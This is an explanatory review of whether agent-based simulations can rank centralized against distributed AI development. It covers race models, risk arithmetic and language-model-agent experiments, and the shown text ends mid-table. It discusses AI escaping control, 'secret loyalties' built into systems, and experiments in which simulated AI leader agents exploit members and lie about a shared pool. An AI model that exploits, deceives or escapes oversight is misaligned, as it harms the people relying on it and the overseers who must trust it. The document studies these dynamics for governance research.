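# Can agent-based simulations reliably compare centralized and distributed control of AI?

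## What is being compared, and how does an agent-based model compare it?

Control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can rest with a few actors or with many, and governments, companies and researchers disagree about which is safer. For example, a country or group of countries could run a single project to build the most capable systems, or leave the work to competing companies. Developers could keep their models' weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves) on their own servers, or publish them for anyone to download. One system could serve everybody, or each person could have their own. Researchers can use agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many interacting decision-makers, to try out such arrangements before anyone commits to them, but how far the results can be trusted is a separate question.

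All of these decisions are still being debated. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for the United States to nationalize its AI companies, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central management of any kind. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines a coalition of democracies that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. CFG's *Beyond the binary* stresses that nobody can recall a model after its weights are released, and proposes opening models in tiers based on demonstrated safety. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight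 AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) defends open weights as a tool for activists against authoritarian rule. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* advocates a personal superintelligence for every human being.

The word "centralized" can refer to the number of developers, to how many people can use the systems, or to who has the authority to decide what the systems may do. AI can easily be centralized in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a single project could train the models and let dozens of companies adapt them and sell access, or several developers could compete while one regulator approves every large training run. Meta's plan would give billions of people an agent, but one company would supply them all, which is why Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* objects that "access is not power". "Distributed" also has a technical sense. Kryś, Sharma and Egan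 (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use it for training spread over several computing clusters, which a single owner can do.

In a centralized arrangement, one actor or very few hold the most capable AI systems or decide for everyone. In a distributed arrangement, many independent actors hold comparable systems or decide for themselves. Studies draw the line between the two in different places, so their results may not concern the same choice. The present market is somewhere in between. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 figure that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' language-model usage through programming interfaces.

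### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined one version of the choice in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They asked how combining the West's competing AGI projects into one would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the competition between Western companies and remove some of the pressure to neglect safety for speed. Hadshar and Davidson expect the gain to be modest. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could reduce racing between companies without merging them. Competition also sometimes helps safety, because rivals scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes a "race to the top" of this kind as the hope of Anthropic, the AI company Dario Amodei runs, but also warns that commercial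 incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

The effect on the race between the United States and China could go either way. Pooling Western computing power should speed up the American effort, and a bigger lead would leave more room to slow down later, when AI first becomes dangerous enough for caution to matter most. But China might merge its own projects in response, bureaucracy might cancel out the extra speed, and pausing would be politically hard for a project founded to beat China. The lead may also be small to begin with. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, and most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

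It is similarly unclear whether centralization would improve security. A single project has fewer systems to defend and could draw on government protection, but it would also attract heavier and earlier attacks. If it grew large enough, its staff and buildings could give spies more openings than those of the separate companies combined.

The clearest drawback Forethought identifies is concentrated power. A merged project would face no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would feel little commercial pressure to share its best systems, and it would work closely with the government. Its leaders could more easily build in "secret loyalties", hidden biases toward their own interests, because few outsiders would have the expertise to find them. Lawmakers could impose checks and balances, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme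 power concentration* adds that large undertakings have always needed many people (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak), whom leaders had to persuade that the work was acceptable. Leaders with a workforce of AI systems would not need to do this.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad". They tentatively guess that it would be net bad, because of power concentration. That guess relies on a fairly low estimate, under 10%, of the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. They also think that good and bad versions of each arrangement differ from one another more than the two arrangements do, which is a problem for any simulation that only compares "one" with "several".

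Someone who puts that risk higher has a strong argument for a single project. Suppose that each independent project has a 5% chance of producing a system that escapes control and does irreversible harm. With *n* projects and a chance *p* for each, the risk that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 23% for five projects. The same formula applies to theft. If spies have a one-in-two chance of stealing from a single project under heavy attack, and a one-in-three chance against each of three companies under lighter attack, they have about a 70% chance of stealing from at least one of the three. The argument assumes that attack is easier than defense, so that four well-behaved systems cannot prevent the harm done by a fifth that escapes control.

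A developer with a monopoly can also pause without losing its place, and it can refuse the most dangerous applications without handing them to a competitor. Forethought's 2026 note, which tentatively favors an international project over regulated private companies, argues that the ability to pause for even a few months while AI accelerates its own development could be "hugely valuable". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related case for a global project, whose members could choose the balance between development and safety research instead of letting competition set it. The paper concedes that such a project could itself become very powerful relative to any single member state.

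The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because no planner can gather the local knowledge that good decisions need. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters and two local managers, each of whom invests more when ownership promises a better return. Let λ be the factor by which coordination by headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's investment, and let α be the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could secure alone. Central ownership then produces more whenever λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager could secure half the return alone, coordination would have to multiply returns by more than 2.5, though central ownership can sometimes produce more even below that threshold. If the manager's local knowledge cannot be passed on, local ownership produces more. AI weakens Hayek's objection by turning such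 knowledge into data that headquarters can use. The model counts only economic output, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that economic centralization can bring political centralization with it. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, also disputes the economic case for centralization, arguing that breakthroughs come from many independent experiments.

The repetition argument has weak points. Projects that share methods and suppliers would tend to fail together, which brings the risk from five projects closer to the risk from one. A safety technique discovered at one company could lower *p* at all of them. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build. Meta, which has a commercial interest in the answer, denies that attack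 beats defense. It argues that if everyone had a superintelligent security expert, everyone's systems would be harder to break into.

To settle this by simulation, a modeler would have to assign a number or a rule to each disputed point. Forethought lists most of the following points as open questions.

| Unknown quantity | A higher value favors |
|---|---|
| Harm a dangerous system can do before other systems stop it | One project |
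| Tendency of separate projects to fail for the same reason | Several projects |
| Speed gained by pooling computing power | One project |
| China's acceleration in response to a merger | Several projects |
| Ability of regulation to calm racing between companies | Several projects |
| Security advantage of a merged project | One project |
| Extra effort attackers devote to a single target | Several projects |
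| Power that would concentrate even without a merger | One project |
| Strength of the checks on a merged project | One project |

A simulation cannot determine how much weight to give each outcome. Whether a smaller chance of losing control to AI is worth a larger chance of dictatorship is a question of values.

### How an agent-based model works

The modeler first chooses the agents, which can be people, firms or states. In a model of AI control, they might be AI projects and the governments that monitor them. Each agent gets rules that connect what it observes to what it does. A project might cut its safety spending whenever a rival pulls ahead. Some recent models instead use language-model agents, whose choices come from prompting a large language model. The agents act in an environment, such as a map, a market or a limited supply of chips. Random draws determine what the rules don't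 specify, such as who moves first or whether an accident happens in a given month.

The program then moves forward in steps, and at each step agents respond to a situation partly shaped by other agents' earlier moves. A single run means little because chance affects the result, so the modeler repeats the simulation hundreds or thousands of times with fresh random draws and records an outcome measure, such as the share of runs that end in catastrophe. To compare two arrangements, the modeler changes only the arrangement and compares the two sets of runs.

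The classic small example is the housing model in Schelling (1971), *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, in which members of two groups choose where to live by looking at their neighbors. Thomas Schelling, an economist, first ran it with coins and graph paper. In the version that Runestone Academy's *Schelling's Model* teaches, red and blue agents occupy a grid of houses, about 10% of which are empty. Each house has eight neighbors, and an agent is content if at least two of them share its color. At each step, the program picks an agent at random and moves it to an empty house if it is not content. After many steps, the grid sorts into large blocks of a single color, although no agent needs more than two similar neighbors.

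Mild preferences can therefore produce strong segregation. Schelling's model doesn't show whether they did so in any real city, and it includes no segregation laws. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a notebook page that calls the model extremely beautiful, says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation arose in America.

Modelers have several ways to relate a model on a grid to a real city. Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output fits known data, for instance by finding the contentment threshold that best reproduces a census map. Validation means testing whether the model represents its target well enough for a stated purpose, using evidence that did not go into building it. Modelers disagree about what should count as passing. An out-of-sample forecast is scored on data that was not used to fit the model. For example, a modeler might fit the threshold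 to one census and score the model on the next. A real-time forecast is a stricter test because the forecaster records it before anyone knows the outcome.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or rules change. The inputs in *Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1969) were the ratio of the two groups, the demand for similar neighbors and the size of the neighborhood, and a modeler can vary each across a range. Changing the rules can matter just as much. *The Schelling model of segregation*, an online implementation, lets users change how a household decides whether a new location is acceptable, and this alone can greatly alter the overall pattern. Such a rule is a structural assumption, meaning a choice about who the agents are, what they can do or how they interact.

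### What a reliable comparison requires

A model reliably compares centralized and distributed control of AI if it ranks them correctly on a specified outcome, the ranking holds under reasonable changes to the model's assumptions, and the model does better than a simpler method.

A comparison has to specify the outcome because the ranking of the arrangements can change from one outcome to another. For example, a single project might cause fewer accidents but more coups. Correctness is the hardest condition to check because nobody can run the coming decades once with one AI project and again with five. The evidence therefore has to come largely from subjects where agent-based models have been tested against real outcomes, such as wars, markets and institutions.

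"Reasonable" changes are those that informed people argue about, including every row of the table above. If having one project looks safer when attack beats defense, and having several looks safer when it does not, the simulation has identified an assumption worth investigating but has not ranked the arrangements.

If *n* projects fail independently, each with probability *p*, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For five projects with a 5% chance each, that is about 23%, and simulating them thousands of times would give the same figure. An agent-based model is worth using only if interactions between projects, such as reacting to each other's speed or copying each other's safety methods, move the answer in the right direction.

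A model doesn't need to forecast the level of risk or the date AGI arrives to compare the two arrangements. If the true risks were 2% under one arrangement and 3% under the other, a model that put them at 20% and 30% would overstate both tenfold but still rank them correctly. It could do so even if its date for AGI were wrong by decades. The levels matter when an arrangement lowers one risk but raises another, because a government deciding whether to accept a higher risk of a coup in exchange for a lower risk of an accident needs to know how much each risk would change.

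## What do simple models say about the number of AI holders?

Simple models give conflicting answers about whether AI is safer with one holder or with many, and a small calculation shows where the conflict comes from. The numbers in it are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that anyone who holds a powerful AI system is reckless with a probability of 0.1, independently of everyone else. With one holder, the chance of disaster is 10%. With nine holders, it depends on how many reckless ones it takes to cause a disaster. If each of *n* holders is reckless with probability *p*, and a disaster needs at least *k* reckless holders, then

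P(disaster) = the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* holders out of *n*. For nine holders, the result is 61% if one reckless holder is enough, 22.5% if it takes two, 5.3% if it takes three and 0.09% if it takes five.

The threshold *k* reflects the balance between attack and defense, and it is low when attack is easier. If *k* is five, careful holders can contain up to four reckless ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that experts in early polling lean toward the view that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. That is a reason to take low values of *k* seriously, but cyberattacks are only one route to a disaster, and the advantage may not last.

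The result also depends on the assumption that holders are independent. If all nine holders run the same system, and the recklessness comes from the system rather than its owner, they fail together and the chance of disaster is 10% again. If three suppliers serve three holders each, one bad supplier produces three reckless holders at once.

| Reckless holders needed | Nine holders, nine systems | Nine holders, three systems | Nine holders, one system |
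|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 27% | 10% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 27% | 10% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 27% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 2.8% | 10% |

If a disaster takes three reckless holders, nine holders with separate systems are about half as risky as a single holder, but nine holders who share three systems are almost three times as risky as a single holder. The modeler's assumptions about the threshold and the correlation between holders therefore determine which arrangement ranks as safer.

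The example also keeps *p* at 0.1 however many holders there are. Developers might take more risks when they have more rivals, and most formal models of AI races are built to examine whether they would.

### Racing to be first

The best-known race model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Safety can change a score by at most 1, so a larger μ makes capability matter more relative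 to skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. They begin with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team wins, which has a 1/*n* chance of happening, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), which leaves a disaster risk of 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and a team's own safety cuts can cause a disaster only if it wins.

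The result changes if teams know their own capability but not their rivals'. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so the weak teams take the risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, again up to 1, and close races are the dangerous ones. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

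| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. It helps slightly when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because a weak, corner-cutting team is unlikely to beat four others. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. When capabilities are public, extra teams shrink the leader's likely advantage, so the leader takes fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge would usually reduce the danger, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

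The model is less useful for comparing several teams with just one. A team with no rivals has nothing to gain from cutting safety, so in the model it would choose total safety and never cause a disaster. This result depends on the assumption that precautions have no drawback except their effect on the race. A real monopolist might cut safety to save money, misjudge a danger or rush its own staff. Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, whereas every holder in the nine-holder example is a possible source of harm. Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate μ or *e* from data, so the model does not show which column of the table applies to AI.

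### What rivals know about each other

Risk is lowest in every column of the table when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is an example of what Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk that spreading true information will cause harm. It matters for the choice between centralized and distributed control because distributed development often involves open publication, from which competitors can learn how close they are to one another.

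Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that part of the effect depends on an extreme assumption in *Racing to the Precipice*, that the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Their model adds luck to a race between two teams. If the scores differ by *d*, the leader's odds of winning are exp(*md*), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. In one set of simulations, public information was more dangerous than private information only when *m* was above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

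In this model, publishing capabilities leads closely matched teams to cut corners to get ahead, but it leads teams that are far apart to compete less. When luck plays a large part in the race, the second effect is larger. Keeping everyone ignorant is still at least as safe as either alternative, though real developers usually know something about their own progress.

Emery and colleagues also let the losing team cause harm. They make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's precautions and the loser's. The race becomes more dangerous as the weight on the loser's precautions grows, partly because losers tend to be weak teams that take fewer precautions, and partly because each team can rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

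The model has only two teams, so it cannot show what a third would do. Several newer models have the same limit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard to explore when self-interest would lead countries to a moratorium. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms advance while a safety threshold steadily rises, and a leader that gets too far above the threshold pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too.

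### More than two developers

Mattias Polborn, an economist, has helped to build two models that give opposite answers. In Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each of *N* players decides how much to restrain its technology. Less restraint makes the technology stronger, but a catastrophe kills everyone if the least restrained version crosses an unknown threshold. Let *v* be the value of winning, on a scale where a catastrophe costs 1, and let α measure how strongly the prize goes to the most powerful technology. In Polborn's worked example, the probability of catastrophe is

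P = 1 / [1 + (*N*²/(*N* − 1)) × (1 + *v*/*N*)/(α*v*)]

With α at 30 and *v* at 0.1, the risk is 42% for two players and 23% for nine. A slight advantage is less likely to beat eight rivals than one, so players gain less from loosening their restraints, while their own death would be just as bad for them. A single developer would be safer than either group, so the risk is highest with two developers.

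This result depends on the players settling on the safest equilibrium. Total recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a player who holds back while everyone else is reckless loses ground without making anyone safer. Polborn cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that the best equilibrium is a natural one for players to coordinate on in such games, but hostile governments or companies might fail to do so.

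Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the chance of "doom" rises. Past a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether it took part or not, so it may as well try to win. A publicly funded project that puts safety first could slow the private firms down.

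The players in Polborn's 2025 paper can loosen their restraints without using any resources, while the firms in the 2026 paper must divert resources from safety to go faster. Both are reasonable simplifications of what an AI company does. Two people who had each read only one of the papers could confidently reach opposite conclusions about whether nine developers are safer than two.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts more of the AI industry into the equations. Each lab runs its own computing power and chooses how much of it to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them. Gan calculates a hurdle, which is how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it:

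hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The prize makes up a share π of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much arriving early helps a lab win it. At the chosen κ, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If a rule set the same pace for every lab to maximize their joint value, the hurdle would be only 0.25% a month, because no lab could improve its odds of winning the prize by hurrying.

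The resulting probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Under the common rule it is 6%. The rule therefore changes the probability much more than going from two labs to five does, which fits Forethought's view that good and bad versions of one arrangement can differ more than different arrangements do.

These percentages are illustrative, not measured. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would put half of their computing power into research, as they do in that scenario. The figures for other numbers of labs come from the same setup. Gan also assumes that adding labs leaves the total hazard unchanged if they all work at the same pace, so that only their incentives change. In an alternative version where each new lab brings its own hazard, labs may slow down as others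 join, but the total risk still rises between one lab and five.

Openness has the opposite effect in Gan's model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. The model therefore supports concentrating research in fewer labs but distributing their findings widely. However, the openness result assumes complete and immediate publication, while real releases are late and partial. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals and counts only the danger from misaligned AI, so the model omits the risk of terrorists using the published findings.

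Models of open release have to include those other users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines the decision to publish a model's weights after development, and separately measures how long withholding them would delay each actor. This is better than counting holders, because withholding a model would hardly delay someone who could download a close substitute, but might delay someone without access to one by years.

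Correlation between AI systems can also change how developers behave. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first. Releasing early wins market share, which is worth most when both systems are safe, because a rival with an unsafe system would have dropped out anyway. Systems built on similar technologies are more likely to both be safe, so similarity makes the firms more likely to race to release before testing. It can also make both firms wait, each hoping to learn from the other's release. In the nine-holder example, sharing one system only makes failures happen together. Choi and colleagues show that it could also change the chance that anyone releases a dangerous system.

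### Developers that copy success

All of these models assume that developers calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers tend to copy the strategies of those who earn more, which brings it closer to an agent-based model. In its simulations, 100 developers compete in pairs over many rounds. A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start out safe and then copy its opponent's last move. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and work *s* times as fast, but they risk a setback that destroys their winnings.

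In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. If both developers act safely, each gets half of it on average. If both act unsafely, they finish *s* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*ᵣ, where *p*ᵣ is the risk of a setback. Acting safely is better for the pair when *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize, and others copy it, so safe behavior spreads only when *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

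If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues argue that regulation helps only between them. Below 33%, cutting corners makes everyone better off, so safety rules reduce welfare. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behavior spreads even though everyone would do better by being safe. Above 78%, developers are careful without regulation. With more than two teams, the middle zone grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone unsafe who wins the race. In short races, it grows so much that the zone where developers are careful on their own disappears.

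When the prize is far off, developers care more about their income along the way, and safe behavior is more common. The chance of getting caught matters more than speed. Han and colleagues find that under some conditions in these long races, regulators should encourage more risk-taking.

The argument that regulation can do harm depends on who bears the loss from a setback. In the main model, the unsafe developer loses its own winnings, and welfare is the average payoff of the developers. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which the damage spreads to other developers in the race, and the results for short races held. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race. A 30% risk may be worth taking when a company could lose a product launch, but not when everyone in a society could die.

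Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the AI race were hard to get. Later papers added detail to the same framework. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) places unequal developers on networks, and *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) tests rewards and punishments for compliance.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices raised a participant's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on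 the group.

Before running the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. The 2019 model gives a threshold of 78%, between these two values, for the same speed advantage, but the experiment's rules were different enough that this threshold does not apply exactly. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to act unsafely after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

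Fernández Domingos and Han then built a new evolutionary model with four strategies, and it reproduced the broad pattern. The best fit came from simulated players who barely responded to differences in payoffs and often changed strategy at random. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the strategies and settings after seeing the results, so this fit is calibration rather than validation. The races also had only two players, so the experiment can't be used to compare different numbers of developers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and has language models play it.

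### Simulated societies

Two other works use agent-based ideas to study AI's effect on society as a whole. Carl Pabo's *Cognitive Scaffolds for a Human Future* (2025) divides society into 34 groups, including venture capitalists, skilled workers, regulators, parents and AI systems. Pabo lists what each group is likely to do and thinks through how its actions would affect the others. For example, venture capitalists speed up AI development by funding it, which makes regulators' work harder.

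Pabo calls this an agent-based model, but it has no equations and does not run on a computer. Pabo's expectations determine how the groups behave, and the main rule is that they act selfishly. The central conclusion, that AI will benefit society only if the good side effects of selfish actions outweigh the bad ones, nearly restates that rule. Pabo invites readers to change the groups and their behavior. The model does not compare centralized and distributed control, but its list of groups could help a modeler who might otherwise include only AI companies.

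*Do AI Agents Trump Human Agency?* is a computer simulation written in NetLogo. It has four types of agents: cooperators, defectors, "super-reciprocators", who amplify cooperation, and free riders. Cooperation lasted only when a resource setting was at least 6. Sparse populations formed a consensus, while crowded ones broke into competing groups. The scale of the study is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives 157,097 iterations, while the author's summary, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, gives a population of 157,000 agents.

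The simulation cannot support the author's conclusion that human judgment loses ground as AI agents become more aligned, because none of its four agent types represents a human. "Alignment" here measures how similarly the agents behave, not whether an AI system does what people want, and it stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 in every condition. The author connects the results to the real world through an analogy with AI hiring software, but did not use data from such software to choose the model's settings. The experiments change the agents' resources, density and network, but not who controls them, and the four types could just as easily stand for people or companies as for AI.

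## What happens when language-model agents act out the two arrangements?

In the models above, the modeler decides in advance how a developer reacts to its rivals. Language-model agents choose their own actions, so the modeler does not have to write a rule for every case. Several research groups published such experiments in 2026, with mixed results. Agents that started under one leader suffered more exploitation than those that started out independent. But when people shared a budget or a calendar, one agent serving all of them usually did better than a separate agent for each. In a game about attack and restraint, three players fought more often than two.

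### Leaders whose members can leave

In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) study a game in which each agent can stay independent or join a group led by another agent, the center. Every group loses a fixed amount κ per round, split equally among its *m* members, so each member loses less in a bigger group. Members other than the center also lose ℓ per round by giving up control. The center can exploit any of these members, taking *d* per round from each one it exploits. Nobody can leave during a term of *L* rounds, and after each round the game continues with probability δ.

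A group with an honest center is worth joining if the saving, κ − κ/*m*, is at least ℓ. The smallest attractive group therefore satisfies

*m* ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ)

The largest accountable group depends on what the center loses when a member leaves. Suppose the center exploits one member for a whole term, and the member then notices and leaves with probability α. The center's share of the cost rises from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1), which is an increase of κ/[*m*(*m* − 1)] in every later round. The threat of leaving is enough to keep the center honest if

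*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / [*d*(1 − δᴸ)]

In a large group, one departure barely changes the center's share, so the threat of leaving is weak. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set κ to 1, ℓ to 0.6, *d* to 0.4, δ to 0.99, *L* to 5 and α to 1. With these values, the smallest attractive group has three members. The right-hand side of the second formula is about 48.5, so the largest accountable group has seven members (7 × 6 is 42, but 8 × 7 is 56). Thirty agents would therefore need at least five centers. Such a system is polycentric, meaning that several independent centers of authority compete for members.

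If members notice exploitation and leave only half the time, the right-hand side falls to about 24.3. The largest accountable group then has five members, so 30 agents need at least six centers. Longer terms also weaken the threat. With terms of 20 rounds and α back at 1, the largest accountable group has three members.

The formula's result depends heavily on its assumption that nobody replaces a member who leaves. In a group of seven, the center gains about 1.96 by exploiting one member for a term and loses about 2.26 if that member leaves for good. If a newcomer fills the place one term later, the loss is only about 0.11, and exploitation would be a net gain for the center in any group of three or more.

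Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had 30 agents play the game for 20 terms, in five matched pairs of runs. All the agents used GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. In the centralized version, a randomly chosen agent began as the center of a group containing everyone. In the decentralized version, all the agents began independent, one volunteer became a center, and the others decided whether to join. After that, the rules were the same in both versions. Exploited members had to leave at the end of the term but could sometimes return later, and centers could recruit replacements.

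| Outcome | Centralized start | Decentralized start |
|---|---|---|
| Terms with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Exploitation of members after the first term, as a share of their rounds | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centers' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Other members' share of the gains | −4.4% | 8.1% |

The centers' share can exceed 100% because they took more from their members than the members saved by joining. In four of the five runs with a centralized start, members as a whole ended up worse off than if they had stayed independent, while in all five with a decentralized start they ended up better off.

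The two versions differed only in their starting point, so the experiment does not compare a permanent monopoly with permanent competition. All ten runs became polycentric at some point, and groups in both versions grew, broke up and formed again. Some groups reached 14 members, twice the supposed limit. The 10.7-point difference in exploitation shows that an early concentration of authority can have lasting effects, but this result comes from only five pairs of runs.

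The agents' instructions probably raised the level of exploitation, because they told every agent to maximize its own payoff and described exploitation neutrally as an "alternative treatment". The choice of model also mattered. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, 1,988 of the decisions that Luna centers had faced, it chose to exploit additional members in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Where only Sol did so, its explanations were mostly about replacing the members who left, while Luna's were mostly about the higher costs that would follow.

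Sol also reversed the ranking of the two versions. Luna centers began new exploitation more often after a centralized start (36.4% of decisions) than after a decentralized one (28.1%). Given the same decisions, Sol began new exploitation less often after a centralized start (38.6%) than after a decentralized one (44.3%). Sol was responding to situations that Luna agents had created, so a society of Sol agents might have developed differently. Even so, the apparent advantage of a decentralized start may not carry over to another model.

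In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), members cannot leave a powerful agent. Four agents take money from a shared pool of $120, and whatever remains doubles after each round, up to $120. In one version, the agents are equals who can each take up to $30. In another, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains.

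Borah's main results cover six models, with five runs each. Across the models, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in an average of 90% of runs with equal agents, 47% with a boss and 23% with a king. When the king could also lie about the size of the pool, this fell to 13%. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run with a boss and in none with a king, while GPT-4o preserved it in every run of both kinds.

Selfishness alone does not explain these collapses. An agent earns one point for every $3 it takes and one for every $4 left in the pool. If the other three agents take $9 each, a king can earn 31 points once by emptying the pool or about 23 points every round by taking nothing. Most of the simulated kings were bad at pursuing their own interests, and a more patient ruler might have preserved the pool.

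### One agent for everyone or one agent each

A central agent can also have no interests of its own. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, meaning one agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios in four environments:

- In 25 scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running AI jobs, and the budget is too small for all of them.
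- In three scenarios, four programmers want their fixes included in a software release, but there is too little time to test them all.
- In 24 scenarios, urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic. A success requires seeing the patient in time and also rebooking whoever lost an appointment.
- In 25 scenarios, a group places a shared order or booking, and one person makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

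The table shows the results for two Anthropic models when the separate agents could send each other messages. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible value, and the clinic rows give the success rate as a percentage.

| Environment | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
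| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
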